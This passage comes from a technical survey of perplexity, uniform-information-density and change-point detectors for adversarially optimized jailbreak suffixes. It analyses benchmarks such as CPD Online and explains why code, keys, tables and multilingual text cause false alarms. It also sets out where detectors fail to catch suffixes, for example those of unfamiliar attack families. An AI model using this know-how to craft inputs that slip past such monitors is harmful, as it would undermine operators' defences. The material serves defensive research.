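Measuring surprisal per character instead of per token removes one of these problems. If the 60-bit sentence has 40 characters, it carries 1.5 bits per character however the tokenizer divides it. But a character carries more information in some scripts than in others. In the United Nations documents, Koplenig and colleagues estimated 3.03 bits per character for Chinese and between 0.89 and 1.51 for the other five languages. Per word, Chinese was in the middle of the range, at 5.51 bits. Across all their collections, languages typically varied about twice as much by character as by word. A single threshold in bits per character would therefore avoid the bias from tokenizers but introduce one between writing systems.

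A stronger multilingual scoring model should reduce the error from scarce training data. Al Ali and colleagues chose Llama over GPT-2 for this reason, since GPT-2 performs poorly on Czech. But some of the differences in predictability between languages are real, and a stronger model will not remove them. When Koplenig and colleagues repeated their analysis of the Old Testament with a far more sophisticated compression program, the ranking of languages still agreed closely with those from other collections (the median correlation was 0.84 by words). The ranking also stayed largely the same when they divided the words into pieces like those that language models use.

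The most practical reply is to set a separate threshold for each language, using benign text in that language. Nobody then has to work out how much of a difference comes from grammar and how much from the tokenizer, because the threshold accounts for both. It would need to cover how evenly surprisal is spread as well as how high it is. Even with a dedicated scoring model for each of their six languages, Tsipidi and colleagues found that the variation in surprisal left unexplained by their baseline predictors was about 60% greater in Spanish than in Basque (a mean squared error of 14.63 against 9.00). Their texts came from different sources, so genre may account for some of that gap.

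Setting a separate threshold for each language would not account for the differences between kinds of Czech text. It would also require software that can identify the language of a very short message, and a message that mixes languages would need a different threshold for each part. Setting the thresholds requires samples of what people actually send, which are likely to be scarcest for the languages that the scoring model predicts least accurately.

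All these cross-linguistic studies measured ordinary text. They show which corrections make languages more comparable, but not how many optimized strings a corrected detector would catch. Alshaalan and Rodrigues's 2026 benchmark comes closer to such a test because some of its benign prompts are multilingual.

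## Code, structured data and ordinary machine-written text

Much of the text that language models now process, including program code, log files, tables, web addresses and the output of other software, is not prose written by one person for another. UID gives little guidance here because it concerns how speakers word a message for a listener. Spreading information evenly through code does not help a compiler process it, and a random password involves no choice of wording.

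### How predictable code is

*On the Naturalness of Software* (Hindle et al., 2012) compared code with English using n-gram models, which predict each token from the few before it. English averaged a little under 8 bits per token with enough context, while some Java projects averaged under 2.

Those low figures came from models trained on other lines of the same project. A model trained on one Java project always predicted the others less well. For Ubuntu programs grouped by type, such as mail or graphics software, surprisal was typically 3 to 4.5 bits within a group and 5 to 5.5 bits between groups.

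*Do People Prefer "Natural" code?* (Casalnuovo, Lee and colleagues, 2019) found code more predictable than prose by roughly 2 to 5 bits per token across several programming languages, human languages and types of model. Code is more predictable even though programmers constantly invent names. In samples of about 17 million tokens each, *Studying the Difference Between Natural and Programming Language Corpora* (Casalnuovo, Sagae and Devanbu, 2018) counted 283,255 distinct tokens in Java, 862,575 in Ruby and 241,138 in English.

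Researchers disagree about how much code's simple grammar explains the gap in predictability between code and English. When Casalnuovo's team removed keywords and punctuation from code and function words from English, the gap grew to between 4 and 8 bits. Rahman, Palani and Rigby (2019), in *Natural Software Revisited*, found that code without its syntax tokens was only slightly more predictable than English. In a 2019 paper, Casalnuovo's team attributes a conflicting result, apparently this one, to a different way of removing the syntax. Subject and style matter too, since Rahman and colleagues found technical discussions on Stack Overflow about as repetitive as code.

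Casalnuovo's team also ran an experiment that resembles a test of UID. They rewrote Java expressions without changing what the code computed, and the rewritten versions generally had higher surprisal under a language model. Human judges tended to prefer the versions with lower surprisal. Most programmers, for instance, would write `i = i + 1` rather than the equivalent `i = 1 + i`. This is good evidence that programmers prefer familiar code, but familiar code has low surprisal, whereas UID concerns how evenly surprisal is spread.

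More direct evidence comes from code that people revised for other people to read. Rong, Sefidi Esfahani and colleagues (2026), in *Can Perplexity Serve as a Cognitive Signal for Code Understandability?*, examined 171 changes that reviewers had suggested to make Java code easier to understand. The old version had the higher peak in 44% of cases and the higher overall perplexity in 47%. Neither figure differs reliably from chance, so the study doesn't show that clearer code has lower peaks.

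Some programming languages are still much harder for current models to predict than others. *The Fools are Certain; the Wise are Doubtful* (Kotti, Dritsa and colleagues, 2025) scored 2,254 files in 14 languages with 18 models, including recent ones from the Gemma and Qwen families. Shell scripts had the highest median perplexity under every model, and Java was always among the three lowest. The study covers only code, so it doesn't show whether the old gap between code and prose persists.

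It compares files with and without their comments, which are notes in ordinary language. Comments raised perplexity by a median of less than 1% under every model. The effect in whole files may be small partly because a comment can be hard to predict but make the code after it easier to predict. *LLM Agent-Assisted Reverse Engineering with Quantitative Readability Metrics* (2026) reports a significant increase from comments and strips them before scoring.

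### Flat stretches and sharp peaks

Code has a low average information density, but the density varies widely from token to token. Grammar makes many tokens nearly certain. *Are AI Coders Snitches?* (2025) gives the example of Python's "in", which is likely to come soon after "for". New names, strings and constants are much harder to predict.

Rong and colleagues used Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, a model trained for code, to measure how predictable the tokens were in 50 Java methods. Tokens were mostly easy to predict, but most categories of token had a long tail of surprising cases. In a typical category, the 95th-percentile token had about 75 times the perplexity of the median token, a difference of 6.2 bits. Perplexity peaked at names, literal values and types, and sometimes even at separators.

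The following Python snippet adds up one column of a table, and the column has an obscure name:

```
for row in rows:
    total += row["qzt"]
```

Suppose that a model splits it into twelve tokens with these invented surprisals, in bits:

| for | row | in | rows | : | line break and indent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 5 | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.1 |

| total | += | row | [" | qzt | "] |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
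| 5 | 1 | 0.8 | 1.8 | 17 | 0.2 |

The snippet has a mean of 3 bits per token, which is a perplexity of 8, so a filter that flags average perplexity above 100 would pass it. Its maximum is 17 bits, so a filter that flags any token above 15 bits would flag it. Windowed perplexity with ten-token windows would give the same result as the average, because the highest window has a perplexity of only about 9.

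A filter based on the maximum is also more likely to falsely flag long files than short ones. If one ordinary token in 10,000 exceeds the limit, and the tokens are independent, the chance of a false alarm is 0.5% for a 50-token snippet and 39% for a 5,000-token file.

The height of a peak depends partly on the scoring model and the context it is given. Rong and colleagues found that typical token values looked similar across models, while extreme values differed substantially. A name that is surprising when it first appears also becomes easier to predict once the model can copy it from context. *Back to the Future* (2026) therefore measures the surprisal of names where the program declares them. It also compares short names with 32 and 256 tokens of preceding context to see how much their predictability depends on code further back. A filter that gives the scoring model too little context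 could treat a familiar name as new.

### Keys, web addresses, mathematics and tables

Some harmless strings, such as access keys and many identifiers, are random by design. A cryptographic hash, a fixed-length fingerprint of a file, looks random to anyone who doesn't have the file. The earlier proof for random tokens also applies to random characters. If a string has n characters, each drawn uniformly from an alphabet of a symbols, its expected total surprisal is at least n · log a, however good the model is.

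A hash of 64 hexadecimal digits therefore carries about 256 bits, as much as 51 tokens of prose at 5 bits each. Its perplexity depends on how the tokenizer splits it. If tokens average m characters, the lowest perplexity that a model can expect to achieve is about aᵐ:

| Random string | Symbols | One character per token | Two characters per token |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decimal digits | 10 | 10 | 100 |
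| Hexadecimal digits | 16 | 16 | 256 |
| Letters and digits | 62 | 62 | 3,844 |

With two characters per token, a key made of letters and digits would have a perplexity of at least 3,844, above the threshold of 1,000 that Alon and Kamfonas tried. With one character per token, the same key could pass. The token-labelling method of Hu and colleagues might not flag the key even at two characters per token, because its perplexity is equivalent to 8.3 nats per token, less than the 10 nats assigned to an adversarial label in the earlier example. But a model that predicts keys badly would give higher values.

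Encoded data can also look random. Base64, for example, is a common way to write files as text using 64 symbols. If the file is encrypted or well compressed, no model can predict much of the encoded text. If the file contains plain English, a model that has learned the encoding could predict a good deal of it, while a weaker model would score it much like noise.

Web addresses often begin predictably and end with a random identifier, so surprisal starts low and then is high for the rest of the string, as it is when an adversarial suffix follows a request. Mathematical notation is more like code, with predictable brackets and commands around less predictable symbols and numbers. Alon and Kamfonas found both among their high-scoring benign prompts.

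Tables produce a different pattern, in which tokens with high and low information alternate. Suppose each cell holds an unpredictable three-digit number that the tokenizer treats as one token. Each number carries about 10 bits, and the separator after it carries almost none. The mean is about 5 bits per token, which gives a perplexity of about 32, a normal value for prose. But neighboring tokens differ by about 10 bits, so the local variance is about 100. A perplexity filter would pass this table, but a detector of uneven text would flag it.

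### Shortened and tuned prompts

Software can also make a harmless prompt look strange. Some programs shorten long prompts by dropping words that a language model can easily predict, because the reader can often do without those words and shorter prompts take less computation to process.

In the earlier example, the surprisals of "She put the kettle on" were 4, 6, 1, 7 and 2 bits. Dropping "the" and "on" leaves "She put kettle". Even if the remaining values didn't change, the mean would rise from 4 to 5.7 bits and the perplexity from 16 to 51. "Kettle" would probably also become more surprising, because a noun is less predictable without "the" before it.

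Deleting low-surprisal tokens can also make the profile more even. Here the variance falls from 5.2 to 1.6 if the remaining surprisals stay the same. By that measure, the shortened sentence fits UID better than the original, although a person would be less likely to write it. A detector that flags high variance would pass it, but a perplexity filter might reject it.

Some programs automatically optimize prompts for accuracy. The fact-retrieval strings that Kervadec and colleagues studied are a harmless example with very high perplexity. A detector that flagged one would correctly identify it as optimized, but the operator would be wrong to treat the flag as a sign of an attack. If a language model writes the candidate prompts instead, the optimized prompt may read like ordinary instructions and not be flagged.

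### Prose written by models

*GPT-who* (Venkatraman, Uchendu and Lee, 2023) uses uniform information density (UID) to detect prose written by language models. It computes 44 numbers for each text: the mean and variance of surprisal, the average absolute and squared differences in surprisal between neighbouring tokens, and the surprisals of the tokens in the most even and least even 20-token stretches. A simple classifier learned from these numbers to tell human writing from that of various models.

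On news articles from 19 text generators, the detector's average F1 was 0.88. The four summary measures alone scored 0.65, and adding randomly chosen passages instead of the extreme ones didn't help, so most of the useful information was in the details of the extreme passages. On academic writing the average F1 was 0.83, compared with 0.98 for BERT, an older language model trained for the task.

Venkatraman and colleagues found that information density was generally less uniform in human text than in model text, and that human text varied more from one text to another. This counts against treating evenness as a sign of human writing. One likely reason for the difference is that software often avoids very improbable tokens when it generates text, which removes some of the peaks in information density. The models tested date from 2023 or earlier, so the size of the difference may have changed.

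Other measurements also suggest that model output is more predictable than human text. Scharringhausen (2026), in *Entropy in Large Language Models*, estimated a lower entropy per word for model output than for written or spoken English. *What is the Difference Between Me and You?* (2026) replaced programmers' chosen names in code with category labels and found that human code was less predictable than code from three language models. Before the replacement, some models' varied names had partly hidden this difference.

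*Detecting Subtle Differences between Human and Model Languages* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2024) examines the order of surprisals instead of their overall level. It rescales each text's surprisals to a mean of zero and a standard deviation of one, then uses a Fourier transform to split the sequence into slow and fast fluctuations. The rescaling gives texts of the same length the same total spectral power, so their spectra can differ only in how that power is divided among frequencies.

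Xu and colleagues tested the method on nine combinations of three kinds of text and three OpenAI models, with 150 human and 150 model texts in each. The best classifier's accuracy ranged from 58% to 83%, where guessing would give 50%. They compared this classifier with older methods on two of the combinations, where it averaged 0.83, the same as a detector that used only average token probability.

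Slow fluctuations were usually stronger in model text than in human text, but they were weaker in GPT-4's stories and news summaries. Some of the signal may come from stock phrases. In the medical data, models often began an answer with "Yes" or "No", while none of the 450 human answers did. A spectral rule learned from one model or task may therefore fail on another.

Model prose may also change as developers change their training methods. Li and Xu (2026), in *Uniform Information Density-Based Preference Optimization*, proposed using UID to train models on pairs of better and worse answers. Despite the name, the method doesn't simply reward evenness. The reward for an answer is proportional to

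α · G − (1 − α) · L

where G is the standard deviation of surprisal over the whole answer. L measures local roughness, as the average size of sₜ − 2sₜ₊₁ + sₜ₊₂, where sₜ is the surprisal of token t. The sequences 2, 2, 8, 8 and 2, 8, 2, 8 both have a G of 3, but L is 6 for the one with a single step and 12 for the alternating one. The reward therefore favours smooth local changes and a wide overall range. Li and Xu chose this partly because information density often changes between topics.

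The best reported results used α = 0.25. At that setting, a single step of height h halfway through an answer of N tokens gives G = h/2 and L = 2h/(N − 2). The reward is then positive if N exceeds 14, whereas a perfectly flat profile always gets zero. Change-point detectors are designed to find sustained steps, so successful training of this kind could make them more likely to flag harmless text.

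After a correction for length, another model preferred Llama-3-8B's answers to GPT-4's 45.8% of the time before training on this reward and 63.2% of the time afterward. SimPO, an existing method that rewards average token probability, reached 60.8% and did better on some other tests, so the two methods performed about equally well.

Rewarding low variation overall as well as locally cut Llama's rate to 21.0% but raised Mistral-7B's from 19.2% to 31.3%. Rewarding only low overall variation lengthened Mistral's answers from an average of 1,500 tokens to 7,221 and cut its rate to 5.4%. Li and Xu suggest that long stretches of nonsense effectively reduce the standard deviation, so optimization can also produce very even text.

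When a filter finds that text departs from human norms, this may show only that a machine wrote it. Ordinary model prose tends to be predictable, so a detector that flags high surprisal shouldn't flag it, but one that looks for any unusual profile or for sudden changes could. If someone adds a hurried note to a summary that a model wrote, surprisal may rise sharply where the note begins.

A test for machine authorship also cannot identify attacks, because language models wrote both the readable attacks in Google's evaluation and a great deal of harmless text. If a detector flags 90% of each, a flag does not help distinguish them.

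### Separate baselines for each type of content

A natural approach is to identify the type of content first and then compare it with ordinary text of the same type. A detector would test a shell script against a threshold set on shell scripts, and a model-written summary against one set on similar summaries.

Kotti and colleagues' results support this for code. When they repeated their measurements on a different collection, the nine shared languages ranked similarly by perplexity (a rank correlation of 0.75), and the correlation was positive for all 18 models. But the perplexities changed with the model, so a threshold would have to be set for each scoring model. They recommend local calibration for a related use, flagging unusually surprising files for extra review. Their study contains no optimized strings, so it can't show how many attacks such thresholds would catch.

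Google's evaluation is closer to a test, since its filter used a threshold set on benign emails and raised few false alarms on other emails. However, the researchers knew that every text was an email. A general service would have to identify each text's type itself, and its mistakes could add many false positives. Suppose that each threshold flags 1% of the benign texts it was designed for, but the service mislabels 5% of texts and a third of those exceed the wrong threshold. The overall false positive rate would be 2.6%.

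Many messages also contain several types of text, such as a question, an error log and a block of code. Scoring each part separately avoids comparing code with prose, but it bases each score on fewer tokens and creates more chances for a false alarm. With five independent parts and a false positive rate of 1% for each, 4.9% of harmless messages would raise at least one alarm. Even a correct label for the type of text may be too broad, because the 2012 measurements found large differences between projects in the same programming language.

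A better baseline can't solve the problem for hashes and keys, because no model can predict a random string. However, software could often recognize them by their format, such as the 40 hexadecimal digits of a standard Git commit identifier. Replacing these strings with a neutral marker before computing surprisal would remove a source of false alarms, but the filter could then no longer check the masked strings, so the operator would need another way to do so.

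## Whether the order of surprisals separates texts that the average cannot

Separate baselines for each type of content can't distinguish an attack from harmless text of the same type if both have the same perplexity, but the order of their surprisals might still differ. A harmless prompt may mix predictable and unpredictable tokens throughout, while an attack may consist of a predictable request followed by a suffix whose tokens are consistently slightly harder to predict.

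The competing views lead to different predictions about texts with the same average surprisal. If search leaves a trace even in fluent text, a detector that uses the order of surprisals should catch attacks that perplexity misses. If the only trace is clumsy wording, the detector should find little difference once perplexities are matched. If human writing varies too much for any baseline, it should also flag harmless prompts. Alshaalan and Rodrigues's matched-perplexity benchmark comes closest to testing these predictions.

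### A running sum of entropy

Their detector, CPD Online (short for change-point detection), looks for a lasting rise in the model's entropy. In a chat service, the user's message usually follows a system prompt, which contains fixed instructions from the developer. CPD Online computes the median, m, of the entropies at each position in the system prompt. It then multiplies the median distance of those entropies from m by 1.4826 to get r, an estimate of their standard deviation that a few extreme positions have little effect on.

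The detector then standardizes the entropy Hₜ at each position in the user's message and keeps a running sum that can't fall below zero:

Zₜ = (Hₜ − m) / r

Wₜ = max(0, Wₜ₋₁ + Zₜ − k), starting from W₀ = 0

The alarm goes off when W reaches a threshold h. Each step subtracts k, called the slack, from the sum, so a larger k makes the detector ignore small rises. The main tests use k = 0. Statisticians call this procedure CUSUM, for cumulative sum. E. S. Page introduced it in a 1954 paper, and it is standard in quality control.

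Suppose that k is 0, h is 3 and a message has these standardized entropies:

| Token | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Z | 0.2 | −0.5 | 0.3 | 1.1 | 0.9 | 1.3 | 0.8 |
| W | 0.2 | 0 | 0.3 | 1.4 | 2.3 | 3.6 | 4.4 |

The sum passes 3 at token 6, which sets off the alarm. The detector estimates that the suffix began at token 3, the token after the sum's last zero before the alarm. That token's value is unremarkable, so the suffix may have begun at token 4 instead.

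Alshaalan and Rodrigues suggest that optimization might raise entropy because a search that must keep its text fluent has more tokens to choose from where many continuations are plausible.

The running sum depends on order. The strings 1 1 1 1 7 7 7 7 and 1 7 1 7 1 7 1 7 from the earlier comparison of UID measures have the same perplexity and the same variance. With a baseline of 4 and a spread of 3, each value standardizes to −1 or 1. The sum climbs to 4 on the first string but never exceeds 1 on the second, however long the alternation continues.

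The token-labelling method of Hu and colleagues is similar. To decide whether a prompt ends in an adversarial run, it in effect keeps a running sum of surprisals, with the penalty for an adversarial label as the slack and the penalty for changing labels as the threshold. In the earlier example the slack was 10 nats, so the method could find only text about as improbable as gibberish. CPD Online compares each token with ordinary text, so it can detect a much smaller change, but it can also raise false alarms on quotations in another language.

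### How small a change a detector can find

Itkin (2026), in *Quickest Detection of Hallucination Onset*, uses the same kind of running sum to find where a model's answer starts to include invented claims. The paper draws on a classical result by Gary Lorden, which limits how quickly any detector can react to a change. When false alarms are rare, the limit is approximately

average delay ≥ log γ / D

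where γ is the average number of ordinary tokens between false alarms, and D is the KL divergence between the scores after the change and those before it. Each token after the change supplies D nats of evidence on average, and the detector needs log γ nats before it can afford to raise an alarm.

If the scores are independent and normally distributed, and the change raises their mean by d standard deviations, D is d²/2. With one false alarm per 10,000 ordinary tokens, the limits are:

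| Rise in the mean | Evidence per token | Minimum average delay |
|---|---|---|
| 2 standard deviations | 2 nats | 5 tokens |
| 1 standard deviation | 0.5 nats | 18 tokens |
| 0.5 standard deviations | 0.125 nats | 74 tokens |
| 0.25 standard deviations | 0.031 nats | 295 tokens |

At this false alarm rate, a 20-token suffix typically has to raise the scores by about one standard deviation for a detector to flag it before it ends. A detector can flag a longer suffix from a smaller change. Selection alone is even harder to detect, because the best of 1,000 samples carries at most about 5.9 nats of evidence on average in the whole text, and the detector requires 9.2 nats.

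CUSUM approaches Lorden's limit only if each step adds the log-likelihood ratio, which measures how much more likely the observation is after the change than before it. CPD Online instead adds standardized entropy, and neighbouring entropies are not independent. Alshaalan and Rodrigues acknowledge both points and do not claim that optimality is guaranteed.

### Results with perplexity matched

The benchmark contains 1,012 attack prompts, each a harmful request followed by an optimized suffix. GCG, AutoDAN and AutoDAN-HGA generated 200 suffixes each, AdvPrompter 312 and BEAST 100. AutoDAN's search favors suffixes that are readable as well as effective, and AdvPrompter is a small language model trained to write suffixes. For each of six scoring models, Alshaalan and Rodrigues selected 1,012 benign prompts, half from TyDiQA, a collection of questions in many languages, and half from OpenOrca,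 a collection of instructions. They matched the perplexities of the benign prompts to those of the AutoDAN, AdvPrompter and BEAST prompts.

They chose each detector's threshold on four fifths of the prompts and tested it on the remaining fifth, rotating until they had tested every prompt. The table compares CPD Online with overall perplexity and with the best of five window sizes for windowed perplexity:

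| Scoring model | Perplexity, AUROC | Best window, F1 | Best window, AUROC | CPD Online, F1 | CPD Online, AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-2-7B | 0.46 | 0.74 | 0.77 | 0.82 | 0.88 |
| LLaMA-2-13B | 0.49 | 0.74 | 0.78 | 0.80 | 0.87 |
| Vicuna-7B | 0.50 | 0.77 | 0.85 | 0.77 | 0.82 |
| Vicuna-13B | 0.51 | 0.77 | 0.84 | 0.80 | 0.85 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.51 | 0.83 | 0.91 | 0.85 | 0.91 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 0.50 | 0.80 | 0.85 | 0.85 | 0.91 |

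Half the prompts are attacks, so a detector that flagged everything would have an F1 of 0.67. CPD Online's lead over the best window is also uncertain, because on four of the six models it is smaller than the standard deviation of CPD Online's F1 across the five test sets. That standard deviation reached 0.11 on Vicuna-13B. With about 400 prompts in each set, chance alone should produce a standard deviation of about 0.02, so the sets probably differed in composition.

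CPD Online located attacks much more accurately than windowed perplexity. On LLaMA-2-7B, 79.6% of the prompts that triggered CPD Online were attacks where the alarm fell inside the suffix, and the rest were benign. For windowed perplexity, the corresponding share was between 17.0% and 46.3%.

Part of this advantage comes from the scoring rules and the threshold. A 20-token window often covers the end of the request along with the start of the suffix, and an alarm from such a window doesn't count as inside the suffix. CPD Online never raised an alarm before the suffix, but its threshold made an early alarm unlikely. A conference poster by Alshaalan and Rodrigues gives the threshold on LLaMA-2-7B as 43.9, which a 15-token request could reach only if its standardized entropies averaged 2.9.

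Since none of the alarms on attack prompts came too early, 79.6% is also the detector's precision. That precision and an F1 of 0.82 imply that CPD Online caught about 84% of the attacks and flagged about 22% of the benign prompts. The rates reported for an earlier, smaller version of the benchmark are 84% and 29%.

### Order, length and peaks

CPD Online's success doesn't yet show that order matters, because its running sum, W, also grows with length. When k is 0, W is never lower than the plain total of the Z values, since the only adjustment is to raise it to zero whenever it would go negative. If a text's standardized entropies average 0.3, W reaches at least 45 after 150 tokens, whatever their order, and the alarm goes off. A 20-token text would need an average of 2.2.

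Long texts score higher even if their entropy never drifts. If the Z values were independent with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of one, the highest value of W over T tokens would average about 1.25√T, or about 6 for 25 tokens and 25 for 400 tokens.

Every attack in the benchmark is a request plus a suffix, while the benign prompts have no suffix, so the attacks may well be longer. Alshaalan and Rodrigues matched perplexity but report no control for length. If the benign prompts were longer, the effect of length would work against their detector, but two of their results are what one would expect if the attacks were longer.

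Lowering the slack k from 0 to −0.5 raised F1 on all six models, including from 0.77 to 0.85 on Vicuna-7B. A slack of −0.5 directly rewards length by adding half a point for every token, whatever its entropy, which may explain the gain. The gain could also come from moving k closer to its textbook value, which Itkin gives as the midpoint between the average score before the change and the average after it. That midpoint can be negative if ordinary messages have lower entropy than the system prompt.

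When the benign prompts had perplexities two or three times as high as those in the matched set, CPD Online's average F1 across the six models rose slightly, from 0.814 to 0.822, while the best window's fell from 0.773 to 0.744. The researchers set new thresholds for each set. This is good evidence that CPD Online doesn't simply respond to high perplexity. Alshaalan and Rodrigues attribute the result to steady entropy in benign text. But Alon and Kamfonas found that benign prompts with high perplexity were often very short, and a short prompt has fewer tokens over which a sum can build up.

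A further experiment on LLaMA-2-7B replaced entropy with surprisal, and the running sum with the highest single value in the prompt:

| Signal | Running sum, F1 | Running sum, AUROC | Highest value, F1 | Highest value, AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Surprisal | 0.874 | 0.918 | 0.734 | 0.783 |
| Entropy | 0.818 | 0.878 | 0.699 | 0.706 |

Surprisal worked better than entropy in both columns, and accumulation made a bigger difference than the choice of signal. Alshaalan and Rodrigues kept entropy for their main tests because the system prompt gives it a baseline. That reason is puzzling, because the model also assigns a surprisal to every token of the system prompt.

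The surprisal result is easier to interpret. The benchmark matches average surprisal but not average entropy, so the entropy version could work merely because attacks have higher entropy on average, regardless of order. Average surprisal can't explain the surprisal version's success, which must come from the length of the prompts, the spread of their surprisals or the order of those surprisals.

The spread of surprisals, rather than their order, is a plausible explanation for how the detectors separated texts that perplexity couldn't. On Vicuna-7B and Qwen2.5-7B, the windowed detector worked best with a window of one token, so it used only the highest surprisal in the prompt and ignored order. Its AUROC on Vicuna-7B was 0.85, compared with 0.82 for CPD Online's running sum, and both scored 0.91 on Qwen2.5-7B.

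Shuffling the values within each prompt and recomputing the running sum could isolate the effect of order. The shuffle leaves the length, mean, variance and maximum unchanged, so any drop in AUROC would have to come from order. Alshaalan and Rodrigues do not report this control.

Itkin ran a similar test on invented claims, using 2,700 model-written texts in which annotators had marked them. One neural network learned from tokens in their real order and another from shuffled sequences. At one false alarm per 100 ordinary tokens, each network caught less than a quarter of the cases. In the cases each caught, the first took an average of 11.5 tokens to react and the second took 15.6.

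Order therefore helped, but less than scoring individual tokens better. Compared with a simple detector that scored each token separately, a better token score shortened the delay by 12.9 tokens, and adding up the scores shortened it by another 4.5. The balance may be different for suffixes. Itkin's detectors had 33 measurements for each token, so they could improve more by combining them well than a detector with only one measurement could.

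### Suffixes from unfamiliar searches

In the main test, the prompts used to choose the threshold came from the same five attack families as those used to test it. Alshaalan and Rodrigues also chose the threshold with one family left out, then tested on that family and the benign prompts. With k = 0, CPD Online's advantage disappeared. Its F1 averaged 0.47 over the five families, against 0.48 for windowed perplexity. CPD Online also scored slightly lower than windowed perplexity in tests with three or four families.

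Most of the fall from about 0.8 to 0.47 is arithmetic. The full benchmark has equal numbers of attacks and benign prompts, but here a family of 100 to 312 attacks faces all the benign ones. Suppose that the detector still catches 84% of the attacks and flags 22% of 1,012 benign prompts:

| Attacks in the test | F1 |
|---|---|
| 1,012 (all families) | 0.82 |
| 312 (AdvPrompter) | 0.66 |
| 200 (GCG, AutoDAN or AutoDAN-HGA) | 0.57 |
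| 100 (BEAST) | 0.41 |

The average over the five families would be 0.56, even though the detector is as good as before. That accounts for about three quarters of the drop. The rest may come from thresholds that suited the other families better.

The proportions can't explain why CPD Online lost its lead, because they were the same for windowed perplexity. But windowed perplexity had an unfair advantage, since the comparison used the window size that worked best on each unseen family, which an operator wouldn't know beforehand.

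AUROC is more informative here because it doesn't depend on the proportion of attacks. With k = −0.5, CPD Online had an average AUROC of 0.90 across the five families, compared with 0.89 for the best window. Only CPD Online's threshold is fitted to the attacks, and AUROC doesn't depend on the threshold, so 0.90 is its average performance on the families taken separately. Its AUROC on GCG can't exceed 1, so it must have averaged at least 0.875 on the other four.

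Suffixes from searches that reward fluency, and from a model trained to write such suffixes, differed from benign prompts of similar perplexity. This is the best evidence against the strict form of the clumsiness view. However, a running sum was not clearly better than a window at finding the difference.

The six scoring models have only 7 to 14 billion parameters and date from 2023 and 2024. Alshaalan and Rodrigues used the same attack messages with all six, so the results don't show whether a suffix written by one of 2026's far more capable models would cause a similar shift. The choice of attacks also makes a large difference. CPD Online had an F1 of 0.98 on attacks released with SPD, a trained detector.

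### Harmful subject matter and entropy across layers

The classes in the benchmark also differ in subject. Every attack starts with a harmful request, while the benign prompts are general questions and instructions. If the model's entropy depends on topic or phrasing, this difference could help the detector tell the classes apart even without a suffix.

Nikolenko, Papucci and colleagues (2026), in *What Intermediate Layers Know*, found that entropy can separate plain harmful requests from ordinary prompts. A language model passes each token through a stack of layers, and normally only the last layer's output becomes probabilities for the next token. The logit lens converts an earlier layer's output into probabilities in the same way, which gives an entropy at each position for each layer. Nikolenko and colleagues measured whether the entropy at a given layer tended to rise or fall from the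 start of the prompt to the end, which is different from what CPD Online measures.

One of their measures, monotonicity, is the share of steps between neighbouring tokens in which entropy moves in the direction typical of harmful prompts. That direction is down for Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-8B and up for Gemma-7b. They compared three sets of harmful requests with two sets of benign prompts, using a layer about 69% of the way through each model. They then tried harder benign prompts from JailbreakBench, which resemble harmful ones in topic and wording. These are the average AUROCs:

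| Model | Ordinary benign prompts | JailbreakBench benign prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.94 | 0.35 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.94 | 0.35 |
| Gemma-7b | 0.76 | 0.44 |

An AUROC below 0.5 means the detector usually scored the benign prompts as more harmful than the harmful ones. Nikolenko and colleagues conclude that the signal reflects how a prompt is put together, not whether it is harmful.

Nikolenko and colleagues also argue that the trend in entropy is more informative than its level. Results in their appendix give some reason to doubt this. The average entropy at the last layer probed had an AUROC of 0.91 on Llama and 0.92 on Qwen3, nearly as high as monotonicity's. On Llama, the maximum entropy at the first layer reached 0.93. A longer prompt has more chances to produce a high maximum, so length may explain part of the separation. They leave comparisons with length and perplexity to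 future work.

None of the three harmful sets consists of optimized text, so the study can't show whether search leaves a trace, but it does strengthen the concern about subject matter. One of the sets, AdvBench, comes from the same 2023 paper as the requests in the matched-perplexity benchmark. If such requests already have unusual entropy, some of CPD Online's success may be due to the requests rather than the suffixes. A cleaner experiment would keep the harmful requests in both classes and replace each suffix in one class with ordinary text of the same length and perplexity.

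### The missing test of uniform information density

As of early December 2026, no published study appears to apply UID measures to optimized inputs. In the nearest work, Venkatraman and colleagues used them to identify machine-written prose, Li and Xu used them to train models on human preferences, and *Surprisal Minimisation over Goal-directed Alternatives Predicts Production Choice in Dialogue* (2026) applies them to what speakers choose to say in conversation. All three measure uniformity globally, over a whole text, and locally, between nearby words or tokens.

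The CPD Online results don't test UID, because a running sum detects persistent shifts in surprisal, not unevenness. The string whose surprisals alternate between 1 and 7, for instance, is very uneven but never produces a large sum.

For the same reason, UID measures could miss a suffix that a running sum detects. Suppose that 20 tokens of ordinary text average 3 nats and the 20-token suffix after them averages 5, with independent, normally distributed surprisals and a variance of 9 in each part. The suffix's higher average raises the variance of the whole prompt only from 9 to 10, and the local variance from 18 to about 18.1. Neither change would be noticeable, because the measured variance of ordinary 40-token texts would vary by about 2 by chance. But if the running sum subtracts a baseline of 3 nats from each surprisal and divides by a standard deviation of 3, the suffix would add about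 13 to it, roughly three times the random variation over 20 tokens.

A search might instead change how widely surprisals vary without changing their average, which an ordinary running sum would miss. Itkin found that invented claims differed from accurate ones more in the spread of the measurements than in their average. A running sum designed to detect changes in spread had recall 6.5 percentage points higher than the best detector that scored tokens separately, though only on text from open-weight models.

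It isn't obvious whether a UID detector should flag even or uneven text. Venkatraman and colleagues found that model prose was generally more even than human prose, so a suffix written by a language model might be more even than the request before it, while one found by token search could be less even. They also found that models with similar architectures had similar UID scores, so the result might depend on which model wrote the suffix.

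The matched-perplexity benchmark would be a good place to start, because its makers have published their code and computed the surprisal of every token. Researchers would need to match the benign prompts for length and language as well as perplexity, then measure the AUROC of global and local uniformity before and after shuffling each prompt's surprisals. Shuffling can't change the variance, so its AUROC would show what spread contributes by itself. Any fall in the AUROC of local uniformity or of the running sum would show what order adds.

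## What an alarm would be worth in monitoring

Optimized inputs are probably far rarer on a real service than in published tests, so most alarms could be false even if a detector worked as well as it did in those tests.

Suppose a service receives 100,000 messages, of which 100 are optimized, and uses a detector with 80% recall and a 10% false positive rate. The detector raises 80 true alarms and 9,990 false ones, so fewer than 1% of its alarms are true. If 4.2% of the messages were optimized, about 26% of the alarms would be true.

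The calculation is simplest with odds:

odds after an alarm = odds before × recall / false positive rate

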